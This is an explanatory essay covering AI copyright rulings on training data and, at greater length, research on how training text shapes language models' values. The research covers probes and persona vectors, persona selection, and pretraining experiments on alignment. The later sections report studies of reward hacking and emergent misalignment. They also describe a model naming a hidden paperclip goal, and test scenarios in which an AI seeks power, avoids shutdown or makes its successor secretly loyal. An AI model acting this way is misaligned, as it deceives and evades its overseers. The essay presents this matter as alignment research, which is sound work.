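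Chhabria has the stronger argument about scale in this exchange, but dilution is hard to connect to the copying of any one author's books. If Meta had left out a single plaintiff's novels, Llama would write romances about as well as it does now. Chhabria addressed this by comparing the present with a world in which developers trained on no copyrighted books. The fourth fair use factor allows that comparison because courts ask what would happen if everyone did as the defendant did. But each author then relies on harm caused almost entirely by the copying of other people's books.

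The dilution argument did not help the thirteen plaintiffs, who had not mentioned dilution in their complaint and presented no evidence of it. Meta's expert found no visible effect on their sales shortly after the release of Llama 3. Chhabria ruled for Meta and wrote that the plaintiffs "made the wrong arguments". He did not need to discuss how courts should treat dilution in later cases to reach that result, so other judges may treat that discussion as one judge's opinion.

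The market harm that Alsup did recognise came from Anthropic's pirated copies, not from what its models learned. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them in a permanent library, whether or not it trained on them. Alsup treated the library as a separate use and held that the pirated copies displaced sales "copy for copy". Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC* puts the settlement that followed in August 2025 at around $1.5 billion, covering only Anthropic's past liability for pirated works. Unlike Alsup, Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their final purpose, which was training.

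### A search tool that lost

Alsup and Chhabria are trial judges, and their rulings bind no other court. The first appellate decision on AI training came from a dispute between Thomson Reuters and a start-up, Ross Intelligence. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a court's opinion. Ross wanted to build a cheaper research tool. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* reports Thomson Reuters's claim that Ross got Westlaw content through another company, LegalEase, after Thomson Reuters had refused Ross a licence.

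When a lawyer entered a legal question, Ross's tool returned relevant passages from court opinions, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI* (2026). It wrote no text of its own. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas held that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes (the ABA Journal's figure) and that the copying was not fair use. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* calls this the first US decision on fair use and AI training data.

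Ross appealed, and its lawyer told the Third Circuit (2026) in June that the ruling brought into question "the core technology of the AI revolution". The judges affirmed the ruling on 29 September. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports that they regarded the dispute as ultimately an ordinary copyright case.

The following table gives the side that each fair use factor favoured in the three trial court rulings.

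| Factor | *Bartz* (training copies) | *Kadrey* | *Ross* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | authors | authors | Ross |
| Amount used | Anthropic | Meta | Ross |
| Market effect | Anthropic | Meta, because the authors lacked evidence | Thomson Reuters |
| Outcome | fair use | fair use | not fair use |

In all three cases, the second factor favoured the side that lost. The companies that won had copied novels, which are much more expressive than the headnotes copied by the company that lost.

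Bibas rejected Ross's defence under *merger*, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to state an idea. The content version of the argument seemed to suit Ross, since a headnote states a point of law and nobody owns the law. But Bibas reasoned, in a passage quoted in Lerner David's *AI Training Held To Constitute Copyright Infringement*, that "there are many ways to express points of law from judicial opinions". The appeals court also held that the headnotes are copyrightable. Authors Alliance criticised that decision in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), whose title continues "Gets Merger Wrong and Does a Disservice to Fair Use".

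The communication version should have helped Ross even more, since its users read judges' opinions and not Westlaw's headnotes. Ross still lost, because it had used the headnotes to build a direct competitor to Westlaw. Sag's current principle is consistent with this result because it makes an exception for significant market harm. The result is harder to reconcile with the simpler principle that copying is generally fair when no human reads the copy.

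Lawyers disagree about how much this matters for chatbots. The Copyright Alliance's view is in the title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Alsup had already distinguished Bibas's ruling in *Bartz* because Ross's tool was not generative. Alsup wrote that a closer comparison would be a tool that trained on court opinions, briefs and articles and then wrote new legal text.

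Under Alsup's distinction, a tool that writes has a stronger claim to be transformative than one that only searches, because its purpose is further from that of the works it was trained on. This is strange, since the writing tool learns more from an author's expression. The result seems defensible for a model trained on novels and used mostly for emails and code. It is less convincing when people use a chatbot for legal research, because the chatbot then competes with Westlaw much as Ross did.

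### The case before Judge Stein

None of these decisions binds Judge Stein in New York, who has cross-motions for summary judgment before him. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. Microsoft has asked for a judgment that training the model behind its Copilot assistant on books and news was fair use. The news organisations oppose this and argue that the companies want to be able to freely copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. Stein had not ruled by early November, when he approved the 56 amicus briefs.

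Dilution will probably be a main point of dispute. OpenAI has quoted 20 of the supporting briefs to Stein, and Rijo notes that several briefs attack the theory. Chhabria thought that a model able to give accurate information about current events could greatly harm the market for print news, because readers of a news article mainly want a clear and accurate account. But such an account consists largely of facts, which copyright does not protect. Chhabria called the competition illegitimate because models benefit from authors' creative expression, and that reason is weaker for a news report than for a novel.

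## Why predicting text means modelling the values of its writers

Judges and the Copyright Office have considered what training takes from an author's wording and style, but have said little about the author's attitudes. Although the training loss has no separate term for attitudes, training pushes a model to track them, because what people approve of affects the words they choose.

### What a clue about the writer is worth

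Americans who support the federal tax on inherited wealth tend to call it the estate tax, and many opponents call it the death tax. In an invented example, half the writers in a training set are opponents, who choose "death" over "estate" 80 per cent of the time, and half are supporters, who choose it 20 per cent of the time. Over the whole set, the two words appear equally often. A model that ignores the writer's stance can do no better than assign each word a probability of 50 per cent, which gives a loss of exactly 1 bit per choice (using base-2 logarithms).

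Now suppose that something earlier in the text identifies the writer's camp with 90 per cent accuracy. When this clue points to an opponent, the probability of "death" is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

When it points to a supporter, the same sum gives "estate" 74 per cent. A model that uses the clue therefore sees the likelier word come up 74 per cent of the time, at a cost of 0.434 bits, and the other word 26 per cent of the time, at a cost of 1.943 bits. Its average loss is

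0.74 × 0.434 + 0.26 × 1.943 ≈ 0.83 bits

A model that knew the writer's camp for certain would need about 0.72 bits, so even this imperfect clue achieves more than half of the possible reduction. The clue can be very slight. For example, if each choice of word is independent, there is a 94 per cent probability that a writer who has already used "death tax" twice is an opponent of the tax.

A reduction of 0.17 bits is small, and few words divide people this clearly. But the same clue also helps predict which facts the writer will mention, whom they will quote and whether the next adjective will be favourable. Gradient updates can reduce the loss on all of these predictions, and even small reductions add up over trillions of tokens.

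Training rewards a model for tracking anything about a writer that helps to predict the text, including age, region, profession, mood and attitudes. Knowing whether a writer is a northerner or a southerner helps to predict their word for a soft drink, and knowing their attitudes helps in the same way. Developers are right that a model learns statistical patterns, and those patterns include writers' attitudes.

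### Finding the writer inside the model

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested whether a model tracks the writers of its training text. He trained a small language model on 10,000 articles from an imaginary encyclopedia, each ten statements long and written by a single author. Some authors believed one set of statements, some believed a different set, and some believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. The text never identified which type of author wrote an article.

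The encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself, but the model had learned to write as one author at a time. Of the articles it generated, 31 per cent fitted the first type of author, 33 per cent fitted the second, and the rest fitted only the type who believed everything. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the model's internal state with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas started the model from the average internal state for the first type, it wrote as that type 89 per cent of the time.

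Andreas also describes an experiment on real text that Radford and colleagues published in 2017. They trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. One of its 4,096 internal units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a rating was good or bad. Setting that unit to a high or low value made the model write praise or complaints.

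Political allegiance is closer to what people usually mean by values. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for it in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The model processes each token through 32 layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Tam trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones from these activations. In the earliest layers, the probe did little better than chance. At layer 18, given one tweet from each party, it would rank them correctly about 94 per cent of the time.

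When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right for only 64.4 per cent of the tweets. This figure and the probe's are on different scales, and the probe had the advantage of training on labelled tweets. But on a rough conversion, the probe would classify about 85 per cent of single tweets correctly, so the model seems to hold much more information about a writer's politics than its answers show.

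Tam then changed the activations along the probe's party direction while the model was writing. When Tam pushed them to the left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" by describing a fairer and more effective way to provide health care. When Tam pushed them to the right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed this to a real Republican congressman, in a quotation Tam could not trace. But a push to the right on "Repealing Obamacare would" still produced an argument against repeal, and some answers still leaned one way after Tam removed the party component altogether. The probe had probably found only part of the model's information about party.

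### Representing, imitating and acting on a value

The same Llama model argued for and against public health insurance, so it can write as a partisan without settling on either side. Similarly, a fraud investigator may be able to predict a swindler's next letter, or even forge one, without wanting to swindle anyone.

A model *represents* a value if its internal activity varies with whether a writer holds that value, so that a probe can detect the difference. It can *imitate* the value if, in a suitable context, it writes what someone with that value would write. It is *disposed* to act on the value if it tends to do so across many situations, even when the prompt doesn't call for it.

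The bridge memoir illustrates all three. A model that represents the narrator's respect for caution will assign a higher probability to the memoir's last sentence, which defends the closure, than it otherwise would. If the model can imitate the narrator, it can write another chapter in which the father shuts down a school boiler. A disposition would appear in contexts unrelated to the memoir, for instance if a user asked whether to release software with an unexplained fault and the model advised waiting.

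Next-token prediction directly rewards representing a value and being able to imitate it, but it rewards acting on the value only where a writer in the training text would have. Andreas makes a similar distinction, writing that the encyclopedia model is not an agent of the first type, although it acts like one when it is in the right internal state.

Even text that sounds sincere is weak evidence of a disposition. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), researchers steered models towards traits such as forgiveness and had them play strategic games. A second model's ratings of the trait did not always match the moves the steered models chose, and the mismatch was clearest for forgiveness. A questionnaire about values could go wrong in the same way, because it tests what a model writes about itself.

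### The simulator view

An influential account of base models treats their values as only imitation. The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus, argues that a model trained purely on prediction is a *simulator*, and that the characters in its text are *simulacra* with goals of their own. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern everything a student does in an exam, even though a wrong answer reflects the student's knowledge and not a failure of those laws.

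Janus bases this partly on how pretraining works: the developer never runs the model's own output to see what results, so nothing rewards the model for bringing about one outcome instead of another. Janus's *prediction orthogonality thesis* holds that a model trained this way could simulate characters with any goals, at any level of skill up to its own, and would play a villain as readily as a hero.

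This fits the encyclopedia experiment well, but the comparison with physics makes it easy to overlook that a simulator can be biased. If opponents of the inheritance tax wrote 90 per cent of the training text instead of half, a model with no clue about the writer would give "death" a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, which is 0.74 again. A lopsided training set has the same effect on the prediction as a good clue about the writer. A base model can therefore favour one side by default without holding any opinion, because when the prompt reveals little about the writer, its predictions reflect the mix of writers in its training data.

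Janus also leaves open whether prediction training produces a network with no aims of its own. The argument from how pretraining works doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the developer scores what the model writes.

### How post-training picks a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that much of this still holds after post-training. They say a base model has learned to simulate many *personas*, drawn from real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, define a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because the same values guide both kinds of writing. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training selects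 and adjusts one persona, which they call the Assistant, and people who use a chatbot are mostly interacting with this character.

The formal statement in *The Persona Selection Model* treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is:

new weight of a persona ∝ old weight × probability that this persona would give the training reply

Suppose a friendly Assistant and a curt one start with equal weight, and the friendly one is three times as likely to give the reply in the training example. One such example raises the friendly persona's weight to 75 per cent, and three raise it to 96 per cent. Real training doesn't calculate these weights. Marks and colleagues offer the rule as a rough description of what the gradient updates achieve, and they think it goes too far to say that fine-tuning does nothing else.

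If they are right, a training example that favours one trait also favours whatever traits went with it in the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues use this to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code makes it malicious in general. Minder and colleagues raise a related concern, that an Assistant put together from fragments of many speakers may have values that no developer chose.

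Some of the evidence is anecdotal but hard to explain otherwise. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, the standard example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that anything in post-training encouraged that goal, so it presumably came from the stories.

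They are less sure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. On what they call the *operating system* view, the model itself remains neutral and every goal belongs to a character. On the *shoggoth* view, named after a fictional monster, the model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. On the *router* view, which falls between these two, post-training adds a simple mechanism that switches between characters and may pursue an aim that none of them has, such as keeping users engaged.

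In one experiment bearing directly on dispositions, the researchers wrote a message, in the user's voice, in which a coin toss would decide between an easy dice problem and a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with the side that meant the dice problem 88 per cent of the time, and with the other side 1 per cent of the time. The preference held across 50 versions of the test, while the base model usually gave the two sides about equal probability.

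The Assistant was not speaking in that text, so its preferences had affected more than its own dialogue. A strict simulator would have no reason to bias the coin. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, which would fit the operating system view, but they admit that the shoggoth view can also explain the result. On either view, post-training had turned what the base model could only imitate into something closer to a disposition.

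### Persona vectors

Researchers can look for a trait directly in the activations. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* for this purpose in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method as follows:

1. Choose a trait, such as evil, and write prompts that call for it and matching prompts that call for its opposite.
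2. Have the model answer under both kinds of prompt. A second model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only answers that clear a threshold on both.
3. Average the activations at one layer over each answer, and then over each group of answers.
4. Subtract the second group's average from the first.

persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation with its opposite

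To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of this vector to the activations at the same layer while the model writes:

steered activation = activation + strength × persona vector

A positive strength brings the trait out and a negative one suppresses it. Researchers can also measure the activations, without changing them, to see how far they point along the vector. This lets them watch for a trait during fine-tuning, or screen training data for examples that would strengthen it.

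The vectors seem to reflect associations in ordinary writing. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness pointed in similar directions, probably because descriptions of anxious people often mention lapses of attention.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied when these directions form. They tested 17 checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining) of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model for four traits: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), rudeness and humour. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the team described a character called Alex, who meant to cause harm, and had the model continue a story about what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet.

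Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and they may have formed earlier, since the method only works once a model can write coherent text. The evil trait reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end. The earliest vectors could still steer the model after all its post-training, even though their cosine similarity with the final vectors was only about 0.3 (1 means the same direction, and unrelated directions score close to 0).

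Post-training on example conversations weakened only the rudeness vector, which makes sense because the examples were polite. The next stage, training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, weakened the evil and sycophancy vectors. Results were broadly similar for a second model, Apertus-8B, whose earliest available checkpoint comes 1.4 per cent of the way through pretraining. The main exception was that evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained model.

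These results are good evidence that post-training works with traits a model has already learned to represent, but much weaker evidence about dispositions. Without steering, the base model's answers to neutral prompts averaged 1.6 out of 100 for evil, and steering raised this by 10 to 13 points. The model could represent and imitate an evil character but hardly ever behaved like one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed. That seems too strong, because reducing a trait until it almost never appears is most of what a developer wants from post-training.

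### Doubts about personas

Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no precise definition of a persona and use the word interchangeably with "trait", "character" and "role". Most of the measurements concern single traits, while the persona selection model is about whole characters. Traits that researchers can strengthen separately form a character only if they also fit together consistently across situations.

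The vectors also give only crude control. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) tested directions for the Big Five personality traits that psychologists use. The directions detected traits well, but their effect on the model's writing depended heavily on context, and a plain description of a personality in the prompt consistently overrode them. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found signs that persona vectors overlap with whatever makes a model refuse harmful requests, so steering a trait can also change the refusals. Failing to find a vector is weak evidence that none exists. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), researchers used a vector from a related model to recover a direction that the standard method had missed.

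Marks and colleagues caution that their own evidence may be skewed, because features a model carries over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features it learns later. If so, current tools would make post-training look more like selection than it is. Earlier comparisons of base and post-trained models did find some features that exist only after post-training, many of them connected with refusals. In one comparison, such features made up less than 1 per cent of the total.

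Reinforcement learning could also produce goals that don't come from any persona. Networks that start from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. Marks and colleagues reply that a language model already has the machinery for simulating people who pursue goals, so training will tend to reuse it, much as evolution reshaped the same forelimb into wings and flippers. Their impression is that their account predicted behaviour no worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they expect the argument that post-training adds little to weaken as post-training grows further.

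*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument, but objects that it will fail for superintelligent systems because the training text contains no example of a kind superintelligence to imitate. A model would have to extrapolate, and it might end up with different values from those people would reach by growing wiser. One reader replied that people who set out to become superintelligent would also lack a role model. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that a model would extrapolate as people would.

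A commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* complained that its supporters could have explained the opposite results just as easily. If training on insecure code had left a model harmless, they could have said that most insecure code comes from well-meaning amateurs. One of the post's authors replied with a case where the opposite result would have been harder to explain. A model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. If it hadn't, nobody would have counted that as evidence for the theory.

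The commenter was still right that predictions made in advance would be better evidence than explanations after the fact. Tice and colleagues' experiments, which varied the descriptions of AI systems in the pretraining text, come closer to testing such predictions, because their paper came out after the first draft of the persona selection post was complete.

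## Whether a model adopts the values in its training text

A model's behaviour can match its training text for many reasons. To show that the text caused the behaviour, researchers have to train several models that differ only in their training text, which takes a lot of computing when each one starts from random weights. Tice and colleagues trained four such models, and each took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end AI chips.

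### Training on stories about AI

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens, of which only the text about AI varied:

- The *unfiltered* model trained on ordinary web text, including whatever people had written about AI.
- For the *filtered* model, the team used a blocklist to remove discussion of AI and unfavourable portrayals of other non-human minds. This took out 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, which the team replaced by repeating other documents.
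- The *misalignment* model trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions. These made up about 1 per cent of the total.
- The *alignment* model trained on the unfiltered text plus a similar amount of synthetic text in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high.

Other language models wrote the synthetic documents as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction and so on. The documents described what the AI chose and why it rejected the alternative.

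For the test, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions based on blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety. In one question, inspired by the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI is asked to design its successor. The AI can give the successor the goals its developers specified or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. In every question, the misaligned option offers something useful for many purposes, such as resources or protection from shutdown. The team told each model that it was an AI assistant and repeated every question in eight formats, with the two options in both orders.

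The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in 2,671 of the questions. The team held out the other 1,503 and generated no documents for them. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

| Model | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment | 9% | 6% |

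The drop from 40 to 6 per cent on the held-out questions is the most convincing result, because the model could not have learned those answers directly from the added documents. But the held-out questions resembled the others, since the same model wrote them from the same kind of literature.

The documents about misbehaving AIs had much less effect. They moved the model from a slight preference for the aligned option to no overall preference (random choice would score 50 per cent), and they had no effect on the held-out questions. Perhaps the web already has so many stories about dangerous machines that more of them taught the model little. The aligned documents often described an AI that considered a harmful option and rejected it, and such accounts are probably much rarer on the web.

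The filtered model is the best evidence about the effect of ordinary human writing, because the text the team removed was natural. Its lower misalignment scores suggest that what people write about AI makes a base model somewhat more likely to choose badly. But filtering also removed much of what the model would otherwise have known about AI. Tice and colleagues think it probably didn't know the considerations that make deception attractive in these scenarios, so it may have avoided some misaligned options without having better values.

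The team describes the test as measuring how a model predicts that an "AI assistant" will behave. They call what it measures the *alignment prior*, the spread of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when told to act as a given persona. This does not amount to a disposition, but developers later use the same model as an AI assistant, and its predictions about AI assistants then apply to its own replies.

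The test was also limited to choosing between two answers, because the models were too weak to use tools or carry out long tasks. The team had included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining to prepare them for this format. A model that picks the right option may still behave differently when it can delete real files. The team could do only one run of each model, so it is hard to say how much the scores would vary by chance, although a gap of 36 points is unlikely to be noise.

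### How a description becomes behaviour

The synthetic documents described what AI systems had done, often in fiction, and none of them instructed the model to do anything. Tice and colleagues explain the documents' effect by *out-of-context learning*, in which a model absorbs a statement during training and later applies it in a different context, even though the statement isn't in the prompt.

Suppose the training text includes many articles reporting that an assistant called Harbour always answers in rhyme, but none of Harbour's verse. To predict these articles well, the model must learn to link the name with rhyming. It learns how to rhyme from poems elsewhere in the data. If a developer then tells the model that it is Harbour and asks about the weather, the link makes a rhyming answer more likely, even though the model has only read descriptions of Harbour's behaviour.

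In the experiments, "AI assistant" has the same role as "Harbour". This fits the persona selection model, in which training text supplies the characters that an assistant can draw on. It also means that descriptions of AI affect a chatbot's behaviour more directly than descriptions of bridge inspectors do, because the developer never tells the model that it is a bridge inspector.

Hu and colleagues at Anthropic used the same mechanism in a 2025 experiment, described in the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. They trained one version of Claude on fake encyclopedia articles and blog posts in which Claude constantly engaged in *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score on a task by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They trained another version on fake articles and posts in which Claude never did this. When given a difficult task that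 it could cheat on, the first version cheated more often.

Training text can change what a model says about a behaviour without changing how the model generalizes from learning that behaviour. Models that learn to reward hack during reinforcement learning can become broadly misaligned, and developers can prevent this by saying in the training prompts that hacking is acceptable in that setting. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to get the same protection by adding synthetic documents to midtraining that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models came to describe reward hacking favourably and to approve of their own hacks, but they still became broadly misaligned after learning to hack. The prompts prevented this in the same setting.

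Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as the association between cheating and other bad behaviour. The models' stated approval of hacking was therefore a poor predictor of how further training would change them. Tice and colleagues also found that their aligned documents did not protect against misalignment spreading from one bad behaviour to others.

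### Giving the assistant values from the start

Minder and colleagues put values into training text through the future assistant's comments on other people's writing, rather than through descriptions of what AI systems do. They wrote a constitution for the assistant. A second model then read part of a pretraining document and wrote a short first-person reflection on it, citing the relevant articles of the constitution. In the bridge memoir, for example, the second model might add a reflection after the sentence about the cursing drivers, approving of the father's caution and citing an article on safety.

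The reflections averaged 53 tokens. They went into about 10 per cent of documents, half of them (by length) harmful and half harmless, but added only 0.55 per cent to the training text. A special marker preceded each one, and the same marker later introduced the assistant's replies in post-training. The team trained five main versions of a 3-billion-weight model on 500 billion tokens:

1. A standard model, with no reflections.
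2. A filtered model, which did not learn to predict the harmful documents.
3. A model with reflections throughout pretraining, or "from token zero".
4. A model with the same reflections only in midtraining.
5. A model with reflections at both stages.

All five then trained on the same 300,000 example conversations, in which the assistant's replies followed the constitution and included reflections of the same kind.

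The two models that had reflections from the start followed the constitution best. They also did better on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients keep getting the drug. When a dilemma included a risky choice, the token-zero model made that choice 18 percentage points less often than the standard model. The two early models ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, whereas the other three ranked learning and creativity highest.

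In a smaller experiment using models with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, the token-zero model followed the constitution better than the standard model. However, it scored only about 2 points higher on the dilemmas, and its priorities had not changed. This is a reason to be cautious about negative results from small models.

The gain on the dilemmas also depended on post-training. It appeared only when the example conversations resembled the reflections, not when the team used the original replies to the same prompts. Minder and colleagues call this step *persona binding* because post-training has to connect the assistant to the persona the model learned earlier. In a further test, they removed every example conversation that cited particular articles of the constitution. The token-zero model still cited the missing articles at 21 per cent of its usual rate, while the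 standard model never cited them. The citations must have come from pretraining, but they do not show that the model cares about what the articles protect.

The form of the reflections mattered too. At the smaller scale, the model trained on third-person reflections scored close to the standard model on the constitution test. This is surprising given the results of Tice and colleagues, whose documents mostly described AI systems from the outside. The results may differ because those documents described what an AI did, whereas a third-person comment on a web page doesn't describe an AI at all.

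Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training cannot install values that a model did not learn in pretraining, but their experiments don't support such a general claim. They tried several sets of example conversations but no reinforcement learning. They also measured values from the probabilities that the models gave to fixed answers, because the models often hedged or refused when they could write freely.

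### Early or late

The two groups disagree about when the added text has to appear. Tice and colleagues tried adding theirs only during midtraining (the last 9 per cent of base-model training) or only in an extra billion tokens after it. In base models, text added later had a larger effect. After post-training, the model with aligned documents throughout chose misaligned options 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for the model that had them only at the end. The second model therefore got most of the benefit from about a tenth as much synthetic text.

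In Minder and colleagues' experiment, reflections introduced only in midtraining did not change the model's priorities, and the model did about as badly on the dilemmas as the standard model. The early and late models learned to predict exactly the same tokens, but at different times.

One explanation is that the first group's test was closer to its training text. Its documents showed AI systems facing shutdown or a chance to gain power, and its questions covered similar situations. Late training may be enough to teach a model how to act in familiar situations, but not to form priorities that carry over to new ones. In Minder and colleagues' tests of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request, late reflections gave at least as much protection as early ones. This fits the explanation, because post-training directly taught the model to refuse harmful requests.

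This explanation is incomplete, because the late reflections also had little effect on the constitution test, which was close to the training text. The two kinds of text may need different amounts of training, since a document describing what AI systems do is easier to turn into an answer than a comment on someone else's web page. Both experiments had only one run of each model, and they used different tests, so it is too early to say that values form at any particular stage.

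### How much survives post-training

Chatbot users almost always interact with a post-trained model. Tice and colleagues post-trained all four of their models on the same example conversations and preference pairs, then tested them using a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The models still differed after this identical post-training, with the unfiltered model choosing the misaligned option 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the alignment model.

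The alignment model became slightly worse during post-training. The team blames its post-training safety data, which covered misuse such as toxic requests but not deception or power-seeking. That would also help explain why the unfiltered model remained so bad. A developer with better-targeted data might have closed much of the gap.

The other odd result is that the misalignment model ended up better aligned than the unfiltered one. If models simply adopted the conduct they had seen most of, it should have ended up worst. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may help post-training identify and suppress it. The timing experiments offer some support for this, since adding the same kind of text late in training instead left models more misaligned after post-training.

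The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, thinks pretraining has only a minority influence on a model's values. Its main evidence is how chatbots behave. Claude does not act like the Terminator, despite the science fiction in its training data, and it seems to share its developer's interest in altruism and animal rights, which most writers on the internet care less about. The group attributes Claude's unintended faults, such as flattery, to what post-training rewarded.

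The group also expects post-training to matter more over time. It cites an estimate that reasoning training would grow from 1–10 per cent of computing to about half by 2026, though it acknowledges that nobody has shown that a training stage's share of computing matches its share of influence on a model's values. It discounts the Claude experiment on reward hacking because Hu and colleagues added the fake documents by fine-tuning, which makes them more prominent than the same text would be in a pretraining mix. Every kind of later post-training that addressed the model's behaviour sharply reduced the cheating.

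Tice and colleagues' experiments answer part of this. They mixed their documents into ordinary pretraining, and the effect outlasted post-training. But their documents made up 1 per cent of the mix and returned thousands of times to the same scenarios, which made them far more prominent than anything in an ordinary library. The point about animal rights shows only that post-training can favour an attitude that is rare but present in the training text, since many people have written in defence of animals.

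Post-training methods also differ in how much they change a model's values. In *Value Drifts* (2025), researchers tracked models' stances through each stage and found that training on example conversations established the models' values. Later training on preference pairs changed them little, because the preferred and rejected replies in widely used datasets express much the same values. When the researchers built pairs whose replies differed widely in values, the same methods could override the earlier values. A value may therefore persist because later training did not push against it, rather than because it resists change.

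Pretraining can also affect the reward models used in post-training. These models score replies during reinforcement learning and usually start as copies of a language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the models on the same human preferences. The one built on Google's Gemma scored forms of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

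Reward models built on Llama generally favoured words about individual achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. The underlying language models showed the same split before and after their own post-training. Christian and colleagues then trained new reward models from each family on identical data. The gap narrowed as they added preference pairs, but it took about 100,000 pairs to bring the two close together. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many.

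This is good evidence that models already have leanings when they are trained on human preferences, but weak evidence about why those leanings differ. Llama and Gemma differ in much besides their training text, and Christian and colleagues did not identify any documents that made one of them prefer freedom. Preferring one word to another also falls well short of having a moral outlook.

The biggest gap in the evidence is reinforcement learning, which neither of the two pretraining experiments included. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the results so far as mixed. In one project, the benefits of training on documents about a constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning. In another, the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during reasoning training, and midtraining did not clearly improve results on more realistic chat and agent tests. OpenAI's *How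 far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that Tice and colleagues did not test frontier-size models or realistic agent tasks.

### Values in ordinary human writing

The synthetic documents in these experiments were consistent and repetitive, and most were about AI, unlike the human writing at issue in copyright disputes. Researchers have published few controlled experiments on whether models adopt the values in human writing, and most of the evidence concerns politics.

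Base models at least represent moral distinctions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven of them for five kinds of moral concern that psychologists distinguish, such as care, fairness and loyalty. It found a separate internal direction for each kind in every model, and post-training strengthened or weakened these directions without creating them. However, the threshold for counting a direction was low. A model may also distinguish appeals to loyalty from appeals to fairness without favouring either.

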